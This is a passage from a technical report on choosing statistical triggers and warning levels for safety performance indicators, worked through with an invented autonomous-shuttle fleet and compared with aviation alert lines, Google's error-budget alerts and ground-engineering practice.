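without a single injury, or more than six years. If one injury occurred, the required distance would rise to 119 million km, almost ten years. The standard's own example uses 67 percent confidence, which would reduce the injury-free distance to 28 million km, while 99 percent would increase it to 115 million.

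Waiting for injuries is no better as an alarm. If the shuttles injured pedestrians at twice the permitted rate, there would still be a 38 percent chance of a year without a serious pedestrian injury, but missed detections at twice their limit value would be obvious within weeks. The operator should still record every injury, because it can't tell from the count of missed detections alone whether 500 of them correspond to one serious injury.

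### The trouble with looking every month

A false-alarm rate of 0.8 percent per monthly check gives a healthy fleet a 9 percent chance of at least one false alarm over twelve months. If the operator monitors twenty independent indicators with the same error rate, that chance is 15 percent in a single month.

Checking the results more than once can also make an unsafe system more likely to pass. Suppose a developer plans to drive 75 million km without an injury, records one injury, and decides to continue to 119 million km, the distance required by a plan that allows one injury. A vehicle exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to 7.6 percent. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test of this kind.

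*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that classical tests fix the sample size in advance, so their error rates no longer hold if someone checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks significant. An operator could allow for this by making every monthly trigger stricter, but each trigger would then detect fewer real problems. Sequential methods are designed for repeated checks and make better use of the data.

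### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, has no fixed window. It compares how well two rates explain the data so far. After T million km and k missed detections, the probability of the data at a rate of 10, divided by their probability at a rate of 4, is

(10 ÷ 4)^k × e^(−6T).

Each missed detection multiplies this ratio by 2.5, and driving steadily reduces it. The operator chooses a false-alarm probability α, here 1 percent, and a probability β of clearing an unsafe fleet, here 5 percent. It raises the alarm when the ratio reaches (1 − β) ÷ α = 95 and clears the fleet when the ratio falls to β ÷ (1 − α), about 0.05. Taking logarithms turns these into two straight lines:

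- alarm if k is at least 6.55T + 4.97
- clear the fleet if k is at most 6.55T − 3.26.

Between the lines, the operator keeps counting.

| Distance driven | Clear the fleet | Keep counting | Raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million km | 0 | 1 to 8 | 9 or more |
| 1 million km | 3 or fewer | 4 to 11 | 12 or more |
| 2 million km | 9 or fewer | 10 to 18 | 19 or more |
| 3 million km | 16 or fewer | 17 to 24 | 25 or more |

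At either of the two rates, the test needs about 1.3 to 1.5 million km on average. A fixed window with the same error probabilities would need about 3 million km. The test needs less distance on average because it stops early in clear cases. It would run longest for a fleet with a true rate of about 6.5, because neither of the two rates would fit the data much better than the other.

Betschinske and colleagues point out that Wald's error probabilities are exact only at the two chosen rates. To guarantee that an unacceptable system rarely passes, both rates must be no worse than the acceptable one. They criticise an earlier proposal that compared the acceptable rate with a worse one, because a system slightly worse than acceptable could then pass too easily. The shuttle test meets their condition, because its higher rate, 10 per million km, is the invalidation level, and a worse fleet is even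 less likely to be cleared. Betschinske and colleagues also found that the method's main advantage is that an unlucky event does not force a restart. When no events occur, the method may be slower. The shuttle test clears a fleet with no events after 0.5 million km, whereas the rule of three needs 0.3 million.

### Watching a fleet that never stops

Wald's test ends once it reaches a decision, but the shuttles keep driving. If the operator started a new test after each clearance, it would run nine or ten tests a year, each with a 1 percent risk of a false alarm.

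The operator could instead keep updating the ratio and never clear the fleet. The ratio is then an e-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as the winnings of someone betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the fleet is healthy. Someone who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100 dollars, so the operator can check the ratio every day for decades and raise the alarm at 100, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 1 percent. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) adds that an average of several e-values is also a valid e-value, even if they depend on one another. An operator with twenty indicators could therefore average their ratios without further correction.

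This method is slow, though, when a fleet starts well and deteriorates later. After a typical good year, the ratio would be so small that it would take about ten more months at a rate of 10 to reach 100.

The cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by preventing earlier good months from offsetting later bad ones. Each month the operator adds the number of missed detections to a running sum and subtracts a reference value, here 6.5, which lies between the healthy and unsafe rates. If the sum falls below zero, the operator resets it to zero. The operator raises the alarm when the sum reaches a chosen level, such as 6.

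Suppose the fleet records 7, 9, 8 and 9 missed detections in four consecutive months. The sum is 0.5 after the first month, then 3, 4.5 and 7, so the alarm goes off in the fourth month, although no single month reached 10. With these settings, a healthy fleet would average at most one false alarm in about 18 years. A fleet at the invalidation level would usually set off the alarm within two or three months.

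The chart no longer limits the total risk of a false alarm over the fleet's lifetime, and a false alarm will happen if the chart is used for long enough. That seems worth accepting for a system that may get worse at any time. Wald's test is better suited to a single decision, such as whether a new software version may leave its trial.

### Who has to prove what

Every trigger also depends on whether the operator lets the claim stand until the data refute it or only while the data support it. At 95 percent confidence, these two rules give very different triggers for the invalidation level of 10 per million km.

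| Rule | Trigger in 1 million km | Trigger in 4 million km |
|---|---|---|
| The claim stands until the data refute it | 16 | 52 |
| The claim stands only while the data support it | 5 | 30 |

Under the lenient rule, the operator acts only when the count is so high that a fleet at the invalidation level would reach it less than 5 percent of the time. Healthy fleets would almost never trigger this rule, but even a fleet at the limit value of 20 would fail to trigger it in 16 percent of months. Under the strict rule, the count must be so low that a fleet at the invalidation level would stay that low less than 5 percent of the time. This protects pedestrians better, but it would classify a healthy fleet as unproven in 37 percent of months.

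With 4 million km of data, the strict rule causes few false alarms. Its trigger is the same 30 as before, which a healthy fleet reaches in 0.1 percent of windows. The choice of rule therefore matters most when data are scarce.

The case for the strict rule is that the operator profits from the service and controls the evidence, while pedestrians did not agree to take part in a trial. Betschinske and colleagues put the burden of proof on the vehicle in their test for release. But much of the evidence can come only from operation. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that only deployment at scale can resolve the uncertainty, but that the uncertainty is too large to justify deployment with high confidence. To address this, it proposes combining testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a good safety culture.

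A reasonable compromise for the shuttles is to apply the strict rule once they have driven 4 million km. Until then, the operator would run few vehicles at low speeds, rely on other evidence, and still act on a bad month. But it would need a way to combine the other evidence with the short driving record.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the new data, and updates it as the data arrive. The earlier bounds on doubt about the whole argument used this method. In them, a small chance of a very bad system dominated the risk until a run of successes made such a system unlikely.

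How long that takes depends on how bad the system might be. Strigini (2025) imagines that 10 percent of new airliner models have an accident probability of 10⁻² per flight. Hardly any of those would survive a thousand flights, but more than a third would if the probability were 10⁻³. Few engineers could defend a complete list of such possibilities with a probability for each. A mathematically convenient prior can hide an optimistic assumption, and data with hardly any failures are too weak to correct it.

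Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can justify, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Many priors agree with that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proved what the worst prior looks like for self-driving vehicles. If the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, and the vehicle then drives n km without a failure, the confidence that its rate is at most p is no lower than

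θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

The worst prior puts all the favourable belief at ε, the highest rate that belief covers, and all the doubt just above p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a vehicle must drive without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. A RAND Corporation study had put the distance at 275 million miles. The vehicle would need only 69 million miles given 90 percent prior confidence that it is a hundred times safer than a human driver, but 476 million given 10 percent prior confidence.

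We can do the same for the shuttles. Suppose that simulations and track tests give the operator 90 percent confidence that serious pedestrian injuries are at most a fifth as frequent as the budget allows, the rate implied by the predicted 4 missed detections. The fleet then needs 23 million km without such an injury, instead of the 75 million required by the rule of three. With 50 percent prior confidence, it would need 92 million, so the method reduces the driving needed only if the earlier evidence is good.

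Zhao and colleagues warn that no single prior is the most cautious for every purpose. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound may underestimate the average failure rate, so an assessor who reuses it to estimate that rate could be optimistic while trying to be careful.

### What one failure does to the result

Under conservative inference, a failure can greatly increase the required distance. After a failure, the worst prior may move the favourable belief to the lowest rate the assessor thinks possible, because a nearly perfect system would hardly ever have failed and the failure is therefore strong evidence against it. If the shuttle operator considers one serious pedestrian injury per billion km the best achievable rate, a single injury increases the required distance from 23 to 114 million km. If it considers one per 10 billion km achievable, the distance becomes 169 million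 km. In the classical calculation, one injury increases the distance only from 75 to 119 million km.

Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who sets no such lower bound and states only a single confidence level can end up with a worst-case probability of zero for future failure-free operation, which no amount of later success would raise. They think this is correct because it exposes how little the stated beliefs support. In an example with somewhat more detailed beliefs, they ask how many demands software must handle before we can be 99 percent confident that it will handle the next 46 without failure. A uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally plausible, requires 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total if one fails. The conservative version requires 46,861 and 52,320, respectively.

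In *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) considers the method too "brittle" for practical use. In an artificial example with five vehicles and 500 miles of driving, two accidents made its predictions too pessimistic to be useful. With no accidents, its predictions were slightly more optimistic than those of a model that treated each type of driving condition separately. Popov argues that this happens because the most cautious prior cannot make up for a model that ignores driving conditions.

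For the shuttles, this makes conservative inference most useful for serious injuries, in the early period before any have occurred. Missed detections are frequent enough for ordinary counting. If an injury does happen and the operator fixes the cause, it is more cautious to keep the old record, including the injury, and assume that the repair made no difference than to restart the count from zero, as Littlewood and Wright showed in earlier work cited by Salako and Muhammad.

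### Confidence for the next few months

An operator can often settle for a weaker claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask how much longer a fleet can drive with, say, a 90 percent chance of no mishap. In the simplest version, the assessor states a prior probability that the system has no dangerous design faults, and the method again assumes the worst about everything else. If that probability is 80 percent, each month of driving without a mishap supports three more months at the same scale.

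Bishop and colleagues apply this to test vehicles that each drive 10,000 km a month. One vehicle drives for the first month, which justifies running three vehicles in the second month and nine in the third. By then the fleet has accumulated 13 vehicle-months and can drive another 39, enough for nine vehicles to run for a little over four months. The assessor is 80 percent confident that the accident rate is no higher than one per 100 million km. They accept zero as an approximation of that rate for roughly the first 100 vehicle-months, after which the small remaining rate begins to matter.

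Confidence from past driving lasts less time when a fleet is growing. If past driving supports confidence in five times as much future driving, one good year covers the next five years for a fleet of constant size, but only about the next year and a half when vehicles enter service at a steady rate. An operator that wants to expand quickly can use this calculation to work out how much expansion its record supports.

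### Pooling the fleet or splitting it

Larger counts reduce both kinds of error, which is a strong reason to combine data from all vehicles, places and software versions. But pooling can hide a local problem. Suppose the shuttles drive 800,000 km a month in an office park, where they miss 2 pedestrians per million km, and 200,000 km a month in a street market, where they miss 16 per million km. The expected total is 4.8 misses a month, close to the prediction, and a trigger of 10 would fire in only 2.5 percent of months. The trigger would give people in the market almost no protection, even though the miss rate there is well above the invalidation level.

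Monitoring the market separately gives very small counts. A monthly trigger of 4 would fire in 40 percent of months, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9 percent. A trigger of 9 over four months would fire in 89 percent of windows, with a false-alarm rate of 0.6 percent. The operator can do this for a few places it has reason to worry about. If it splits the data by district, weather, time of day and vehicle, most groups will be too small to show anything, and with so many triggers, at least one will give a false alarm almost every month.

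Another reason to start a separate count after a software update is that the old version's low count can mask a higher rate in the new one. If the old version ran for three months at a rate of 4 per month and the new version ran for one month at a rate of 10, the four-month trigger of 30 would have only a 6 percent chance of firing. The cumulative sum chart is less affected because good results from the old version cannot take its total below zero.

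Discarding all the earlier data would be wasteful, however, and an assessor can use conservative inference to decide how much weight they deserve. Zhao and colleagues imagine a vehicle that has driven 69 million miles without a fatality in one city, enough to support the claim there, and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the vehicle needs no further driving to support the same claim. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the vehicle needed in the first city, because the assessor had strong prior evidence about safety there but only a comparison for the new city.

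Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a change from winter to summer driving. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving and has 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises confidence in the summer claim from 84.4 to 89.9 percent. The winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. Both results depend heavily on the stated confidence that the new conditions are no worse, so the operator should support it with evidence such as weather records or traffic counts. The calculations do not yet cover software updates, where such a comparison is probably harder to justify.

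The operator can also pool data for some quantities and estimate others separately. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each type of situation. Popov suggests combining the whole fleet's data to estimate the accident rate in each condition, then weighting those rates by how often a particular vehicle meets each condition. A shuttle that works mostly in the market would get a higher predicted risk than one in the office park, even if neither had had an accident. A vehicle's predicted risk can also rise during an accident-free period if it starts spending more time in conditions where it has little experience.

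All of this requires detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that if the data record that a failure happened but not what kind, even an assessor who tries to be cautious may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Their example log includes the software version, the driving conditions and whether each error was a missed danger or a false alarm. If the shuttle operator keeps only a monthly total, it cannot later separate the counts for the market and the office park.

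## Setting a warning level before the invalidation level

The shuttle operator can now tell, with reasonable confidence, when missed detections have reached the invalidation level of 10 per million km, but by then the claim no longer holds. If the operator needs two months to find and repair the cause, the shuttles would either stay in the depot for those months or run without a valid safety argument.

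The operator needs a separate warning level, at which the argument still holds but may soon fail. Lowering the invalidation level to 6 instead would force the operator to withdraw the claim at a rate that its evidence still supports.

Fuel depots fit their tanks with two alarms for the same reason. In the British guide *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, written after the Buncefield depot explosion of 2005, the upper alarm shuts off the flow automatically before the tank overflows. The lower alarm alerts staff so they can stop the flow manually, and the automatic shut-off is rarely needed.

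### What it means to cross the invalidation level

Under UL 4600, a breach means that the indicator's claim is false. But the operator halved the level from 20 to 10 to leave a margin, so a rate slightly above 10 does not show that the shuttles injure too many people. On the operator's best estimates, the shuttles would be using about half of their pedestrian budget.

The two readings are consistent if the engineers attach the indicator to the claim that missed detections stay below 10 per million km. A higher rate refutes that claim. The claim above it in the tree, that pedestrian collisions stay within their budget, loses its support but may still be true. Engineers can make this explicit by wording the upper claim as "the evidence shows, with the chosen confidence, that pedestrian collisions stay within budget". A breach would then refute the upper claim too, without implying anything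 about how many people the shuttles hurt.

In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Koopman and Kane treat a breach mainly as a reason to repair the argument. They distinguish an indicator from a monitor that shuts down a vehicle, because some breaches show up only in fleet-wide records. If the budget allows one incident per 100 million km, a single incident may be the permitted one. Similarly, 10 missed detections in one month do not invalidate the shuttles' claim, but 30 in 4 million km do.

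### Calculating the warning level

The warning level W has to be far enough below the invalidation level I for the operator to finish its response in time:

W = I − d × (R + L).

The other terms are:

- d, the fastest credible drift, meaning how quickly the metric could plausibly get worse
- R, the response time, from the warning until the response takes effect
- L, the lag of the averaging window, meaning how far the average is behind the current rate.

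The fuel guide has a worked example for a tank 20 m high that holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. The automatic shut-off takes two minutes, in which the fuel can rise 8 cm, so the upper alarm is at 19.92 m. Staff need five minutes to respond, in which the fuel can rise another 20 cm, so the lower alarm is at 19.72 m. The calculation includes no allowance for lag because the gauge shows the current level.

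For the shuttles, again with invented figures, the fastest credible drift is 1 missed detection per million km per month and the response takes two months. The operator averages over four months. During a steady rise, that average equals the rate in the middle of the window, two months ago, so the lag is two months:

10 − 1 × (2 + 2) = 6 per million km,

or 24 events in 4 million km. When the average reaches 6, the current rate is already 8, and it will be 10 by the time the response takes effect.

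Engineers who monitor ground movement around tunnels and excavations reason similarly. *The Observational Method* (O'Brien, Liew et al., 2026) states that the time a movement takes to reach the critical level typically determines the gap between the trigger for action and the limit.

Response times are easy to underestimate. The fuel guide divides the response into noticing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning and acting. It calls for the worst-case time because some staff will be new and even experienced ones may never have seen that alarm. The shuttle operator also has to include the wait until somebody next looks at the data. If it calculated the average only once every four months, the wait could add four months to the response, and the warning level would fall to 2, half the predicted rate.

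The drift is harder to estimate because there is no limit on how fast a detector can get worse, whereas a tank can fill only as fast as its pumps allow. The operator can study how quickly dirt, ageing cameras or busier streets have raised the rate in the past. However, a faulty software update could raise it from 4 to 40 overnight, and no warning level would give two months' notice of that. *2nd generation of Eurocode 7* (Schweckendiek and Korff, 2026) quotes a rule for such cases from the new European code for ground engineering. Engineers may not rely on monitoring to show that the design is safe if monitoring cannot detect the beginnings of a failure.

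Schweckendiek and Korff also describe how to derive a threshold directly from a risk target. Engineers calculate the probability of failure for each value of the metric and set the threshold at the value where that probability equals the target. Spross and Johansson used this method to decide when a slope in which rain raises the water pressure needs emergency stabilization. The method requires a model of how the measurement relates to failure. The shuttle operator already has such a model but would still need to allow for its own response time.

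### Even odds of a timely warning

At the predicted rate of 4, the count reaches 24 or more by chance in about 3.7 percent of four-month windows. If the operator recalculates the average every month, the probability of at least one false warning in a year is between 11 and 36 percent. The lower figure is based on only three separate windows. The higher one assumes that all twelve monthly checks are independent, although consecutive checks share most of their data.

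A fleet whose average has just reached 6 has about even odds (53 percent) of crossing the warning level, because its count is as likely to fall a little below 24 as above it. If the rate keeps rising, the next month's check has an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. The response would then finish a month late, with the rate at 11. This delay is tolerable because 11 is above the invalidation level but far below the limit value of 20.

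The operator can improve the odds in several ways.

| Change | False warnings per window | Chance of a warning when the average reaches the warning level | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: 24 events in 4 million km | 3.7% | 53% | |
| Act at 20 events instead of 24 | 19% | 82% | Five times as many needless investigations |
| Shorten the response to one month | 3.7% | 80% | Spare parts and staff on standby |
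| Drive twice as far: 43 events in 8 million km | 3.6% | 78% | A fleet twice as large |

Shortening the response works because it raises the calculated warning level to 7, while the operator still acts at 24 events. This seems the best option for the shuttles, since the preparation also helps if the operator has to act on a sudden failure. An operator that cannot enlarge its fleet could get a similar benefit from counting a more frequent precursor, such as late detections of pedestrians, but it would have to work out how that count relates to injuries.

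A longer window increases the lag, which lowers the warning level. Over six months the lag is three months, so the warning level falls to 5, and a healthy fleet would reach the corresponding count of 30 in 13 percent of windows. Over eight months the warning level falls to 4, the rate the designers predicted.

The shuttle operator requires the data to support the claim, so it withdraws the claim at 30 events in 4 million km, an average of 7.5 per million km. A fleet with the assumed drift adds about four events to the window each month, so the count would rise from 24 to 30 in six weeks, before the two-month response is complete. The operator would then have to withdraw the claim even though the true rate was still just below 10. Warning at 22 events would prevent this but would cause false warnings in 9 percent of windows. The operator keeps the warning level at 24 and accepts that it may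 have to restrict the service while it finishes a repair.

Even a well-placed warning depends on people acting on it. The fuel guide assumes that an ordinary alarm, including the human response, fails at least 1 time in 10. The warning level should therefore not be treated as a strong barrier in a safety case.

### Warning by the speed of spending

Software companies often base warnings on how fast a service is using up its error budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* explains the method. An SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as answering 99.9 percent of requests correctly over 30 days. The remaining 0.1 percent is the error budget. The burn rate is the actual error rate divided by the rate that would use up the budget in exactly 30 days. At a burn rate of 2, the budget lasts 15 days, and at 10, it lasts 3 days.

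To design an alert, engineers decide what share of the budget a problem may consume before somebody has to know about it, and within what time. The burn rate at which to raise the alert is then

share of budget × budget period ÷ alert window.

For 5 percent of a 30-day budget in one hour, this gives a burn rate of 0.05 × 720 ÷ 1 = 36. A service with a burn rate of 35 would never set off an alert at this level but would exhaust its budget in less than 21 hours, so Google recommends using several alerts together.

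| Budget spent | Time window | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | Call an engineer immediately |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | Call an engineer immediately |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | Open a ticket for the next working day |

Each alert also checks a window one-twelfth as long, so that it stops soon after the problem does. Google advises against the simpler rule of alerting only after the error rate has been too high for a full hour. A complete outage would use 140 percent of the monthly budget in that hour, and a service that kept failing and briefly recovering might never raise the alert.

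The shuttle operator can use this method to catch sudden failures that its warning level would miss. At the invalidation level, the fleet would have 120 missed detections in a year of 12 million km. If the operator treats these as its budget, the predicted rate corresponds to a burn rate of 0.4. An alert set to go off when 5 percent of the budget is used in one week would trigger at 6 missed detections. A healthy fleet would trigger it in about 2 percent of years, while a fleet whose rate had jumped to 40 per million km would have a 90 percent chance of triggering it within a week.

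When even the fastest alert would be too slow, Google also suggests releasing changes to a few users first. A complete outage uses up the monthly budget of a service with a 99.999 percent target in 26 seconds, before many monitoring systems can detect it. If a change first goes to 1 percent of users and fails completely for them, the budget lasts 43 minutes. Similarly, the shuttle operator can install new software on a few vehicles first, so that a serious fault harms fewer people before anyone notices it.

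### Where the comparison with software fails

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes an error budget as a tool for balancing reliability against the pace of innovation. Developers are meant to use this budget, so if a service has had few errors this month, they can make riskier releases. The budget in a safety case is only a ceiling on the rate of harm, so a shuttle operator that reached December with no injuries should not conclude that an injury is now acceptable.

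The method also requires frequent events. In Google's example, a service receives ten requests an hour and has a 99.9 percent target, so one failed request uses 13.9 percent of the monthly budget and would call out an engineer immediately. Google gives the burn rate as 1,000, although its own definition gives 100. Serious injuries are far rarer than failed requests. The pedestrian budget allows about one every 25 months, so the first injury would use up the budget for that whole period, and the alert would come after the harm. Burn rates are therefore useful for missed detections but not for injuries.

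Google's remedies for low-traffic services apply only partly to shuttles. Artificial requests resemble track tests with dummies. Letting the user's device retry a failed request resembles a barrier, but a retry cannot undo a collision with a person. Google also suggests negotiating a lower target with the service's stakeholders if users would be equally happy with it, but pedestrians are not part of that negotiation.

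Thurgood's policy makes exceptions that would be hard to defend in a safety case. It lets a team keep developing new features when a company-wide network failure or another team's service has used up the budget. That is a fair way to divide work between teams, but a missed detection is equally dangerous to a pedestrian whether the camera supplier or the shuttle operator caused it, so the operator has to count it either way.

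### What each level triggers

The shuttle operator plans the following responses before the service starts.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| 6 missed detections in a week | Reverse the latest software update the same day and allow no new ones |
| 24 in 4 million km, the warning level | Check the count, investigate the cause and prepare a repair |
| A month after the warning, still no known cause | Restrict operation by lowering speeds and avoiding the busiest streets |
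| 30 in 4 million km, the trigger for invalidation | Withdraw the claim, and continue only under a narrower claim that the evidence supports |

Restricted operation has to reduce the risk by enough, and the operator can check this with the same model as before. Suppose that at lower speeds only 1 collision in 10 injures somebody seriously, instead of 1 in 5. The invalidation level for slow driving is then

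4 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 2 × 10⁻⁵ missed detections per km,

or 20 per million km. A fleet with a rate of 10 could therefore keep running slowly under a new claim while engineers repair the detectors. If the operator has no evidence for the 1-in-10 figure, it has no narrower claim to fall back on and must stop the service. It should also stop if the rate reaches 20 at normal speed, because even its best estimates then put the pedestrian risk at the full budget.

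Ratiu and colleagues point out that the time available depends on fleet size as well as the increase in risk. Ten times as many shuttles would cause ten times as many injuries in the same two months. They also suggest watching for signs that the response is failing. If the same indicator is in breach again before engineers finish analysing the previous breach, the team is overloaded and needs to take emergency measures. If breaches continue after the operator has restricted the service, it needs tighter restrictions and may have to ground the fleet.

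Some responses must be prepared in advance. For example, the operator cannot switch to slow driving within a day unless it has already tested the slow mode. O'Brien and colleagues note that the first version of Eurocode 7, from 2004, required a plan of contingency actions before construction started. It also required monitoring and analysis to be fast enough to keep up with possible changes in the ground. US nuclear oversight similarly ties its responses to four bands of performance.

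The other reason to decide beforehand is that a breach puts people under pressure. Once the count is 30, managers know how much revenue a suspension will cost, and a borderline case for continuing may look better than it did a year earlier. Thurgood's policy leaves much less room for argument. When a service has exceeded its four-week budget, the team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes. If one incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate and commit to a fix for the root cause. The chief technology officer settles disagreements. For a safety case, someone who is not responsible for the service's revenue should probably make the final decision.

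A fixed plan can be wrong for a situation nobody foresaw. The operator should then be free to do more than the plan requires, since keeping vehicles in the depot for an unnecessary week does limited damage. Doing less amounts to loosening the level, so the operator should have to justify it as they would any other loosening.

### Loosening a level after a breach

A breach sometimes reveals that a level was too strict, but if an operator raises the level every time the system crosses it, the level no longer works as a limit. Because the shuttle operator derived its levels, it can test any proposal to loosen one by asking which premise of the derivation has changed and what the evidence is. The premises include the risk target, its division among hazards, the failure rate of the emergency stop, the share of collisions that cause serious injury, the drift and the response time.

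Suppose the operator has extended its track tests of the emergency stop from 600 to 2,400, with the same share of failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is now tighter, which raises the invalidation level to about 14 and the warning level to 10. The proposal to raise the levels passes because it is tied to a named premise and the evidence would have been just as good without the breach.

A manager's argument that nobody has been hurt in five months at a rate of 10 would fail the test. On the operator's best estimates, the 50 missed detections in that time lead to an average of 0.1 serious injuries, so there was a 90 percent chance of no serious injury. At the limit value of 20, the chance would still have been 82 percent.

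Another manager might point out that the shuttles now serve a street market, where they meet more pedestrians and can be expected to miss more of them. This explains the breach but doesn't change any premise of the safety argument in the operator's favour, because each missed detection is as dangerous as before and the budget is still set per kilometre.

The engineers might also propose moving some of the door budget to pedestrian collisions. This is legitimate if new evidence shows that the doors are safer than their budget requires, but the operator must tighten the door limits on the same day. The operator may not use the reserve, which is for newly identified hazards.

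Complaints about too many false warnings may justify acting at a higher count or investing in a faster response, provided that the operator recalculates the chance of a late warning. They are not a reason to change the invalidation level, which depends on how dangerous missed detections are.

Correcting errors in the count is a separate matter because it does not change the level. Thurgood's policy covers both failures that the team counted although no user was affected and failures that it left out. After a breach, staff will tend to look for missed detections that should not have been counted. Unless they search equally hard for ones the count left out, the corrections will nearly always lower the total.

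The same bias affects the premises. People who want to reopen the service will look for assumptions that were too pessimistic, and in a long derivation they will probably find one. The operator should therefore recheck every premise whenever it changes one, and also on fixed dates even if no breach has occurred. If the track tests have improved the estimate for the emergency stop but recent collisions were more severe than assumed, the operator should include both changes in the calculation, and the new level may be lower than the old one.

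## Thresholds set from past performance, and how they compare with derived ones

To derive its levels, the shuttle operator needed a risk target, a model of how pedestrian collisions happen and several hundred track tests. Many operators have none of these, so they set baseline thresholds from their own records. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, has long taught a method for doing this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses both baseline and derived thresholds on one scale, so its indicators are useful for comparing the two.

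### The aviation method

The method needs only the average of the past values and their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the average. ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* gives an example with rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5 for 2012 to 2015. The average is 3.0, and every value is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The alert lines for 2016 are one, two and three standard deviations above the average, at 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5.

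The 2013 edition of ICAO's safety manual combined the lines with three rules. The operator raises an alert if:

- one value is above the highest line
- two consecutive values are above the middle line
- three consecutive values are above the lowest line.

The rules detect both a single extreme value and a modest rise that persists. If monthly rates follow a bell curve, an operator with stable performance will have an alert in about 5 percent of years. With only one value a year, as in ICAO's example, a modest rise would take three years to cause an alert.

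National regulators still teach the method. The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on Development of as SMS Manual*, revised in 2025, recommends these lines for most accident and incident rates and has operators recalculate them every year or two. Under this guidance, the number of incidents in a period is acceptable as long as the rate does not breach the alert level.

A safety case could not rely on that last step, because the calculation contains no information about harm. An airline with ten times as many incidents and proportionally larger scatter would get lines at 35, 40 and 45, so a rate of 34 would count as acceptable.

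The method also sets looser thresholds for erratic operators. If the rates in the example had alternated between 1.5 and 4.5, the average would still be 3.0, but the highest line would be at 7.5 instead of 4.5. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (4th edition, 2018) acknowledges that a more volatile history usually produces a looser trigger.

This edition includes more caveats about triggers. It presents the standard deviation as one method among several and says that triggers suit purely technical systems, such as aircraft engines, better than activities that depend on people. It also notes that Annex 19, the international standard for safety management in aviation, does not require a trigger for every indicator. A crossed trigger should start an evaluation, after which managers may decide to do nothing.

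ICAO's *Safety Management* page still lists the fourth edition, although ICAO adopted an amendment to Annex 19 in June 2025 that is planned to apply from 26 November 2026. According to ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), the new text defines a safety performance indicator as a metric for measuring safety performance, including progress towards a safety objective. An objective states a desired outcome, so an indicator still doesn't have to be linked to a tolerable amount of harm.

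In the manual's example of such an objective, an organisation records 100 runway excursions per million aircraft movements in 2018, decides that this is too many and aims to halve the rate by 2022, with targets of 78, 64 and 55 for the years between. This is a sensible plan for improvement, but the manual does not explain why a rate of 50 would be safe enough. To derive a limit, the organisation would have to estimate how often an excursion injures somebody and decide how many such injuries it can accept.

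### How a yearly reset hides a slow decline

Recalculating the lines every year has another drawback. In an invented case, an airline starts with 3.0 incidents per 1,000 flights and its rate rises by 10 percent a year. The standard deviation of its monthly rates stays at about 17 percent of the mean, as in ICAO's example.

| Year | Mean rate | Lowest line, reset every year | Lowest line, never reset |
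|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.30 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2 | 3.63 | 3.85 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 3.99 | 4.24 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 4.39 | 4.66 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 4.83 | 5.12 | 3.50 |
| 6 | 5.31 | 5.64 | 3.50 |
| 7 | 5.85 | 6.20 | 3.50 |

After seven years the rate has nearly doubled, since 1.1⁷ is about 1.95. Yet no yearly mean has reached the lowest line, because each year that line is set 17 percent above the previous year's mean and the rate rises by only 10 percent a year. If the airline had kept its original lines of 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, the yearly mean would have passed them in years 2, 4 and 5.

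Single months can still cross the lines. If the monthly rates follow a bell curve around each year's mean, 36 percent of months will be above the lowest line, compared with 16 percent for a stable airline. Under ICAO's three rules, the airline would have an alert in about 42 percent of years, or roughly three of the seven. The reset therefore does not hide the decline completely, but each alert could look like a few bad months, and the next reset would raise the lines again. A slower decline is harder to notice. If the rate rose by 5 percent a year, it would double in 14 years, and the airline would have an alert in only 18 percent of years.

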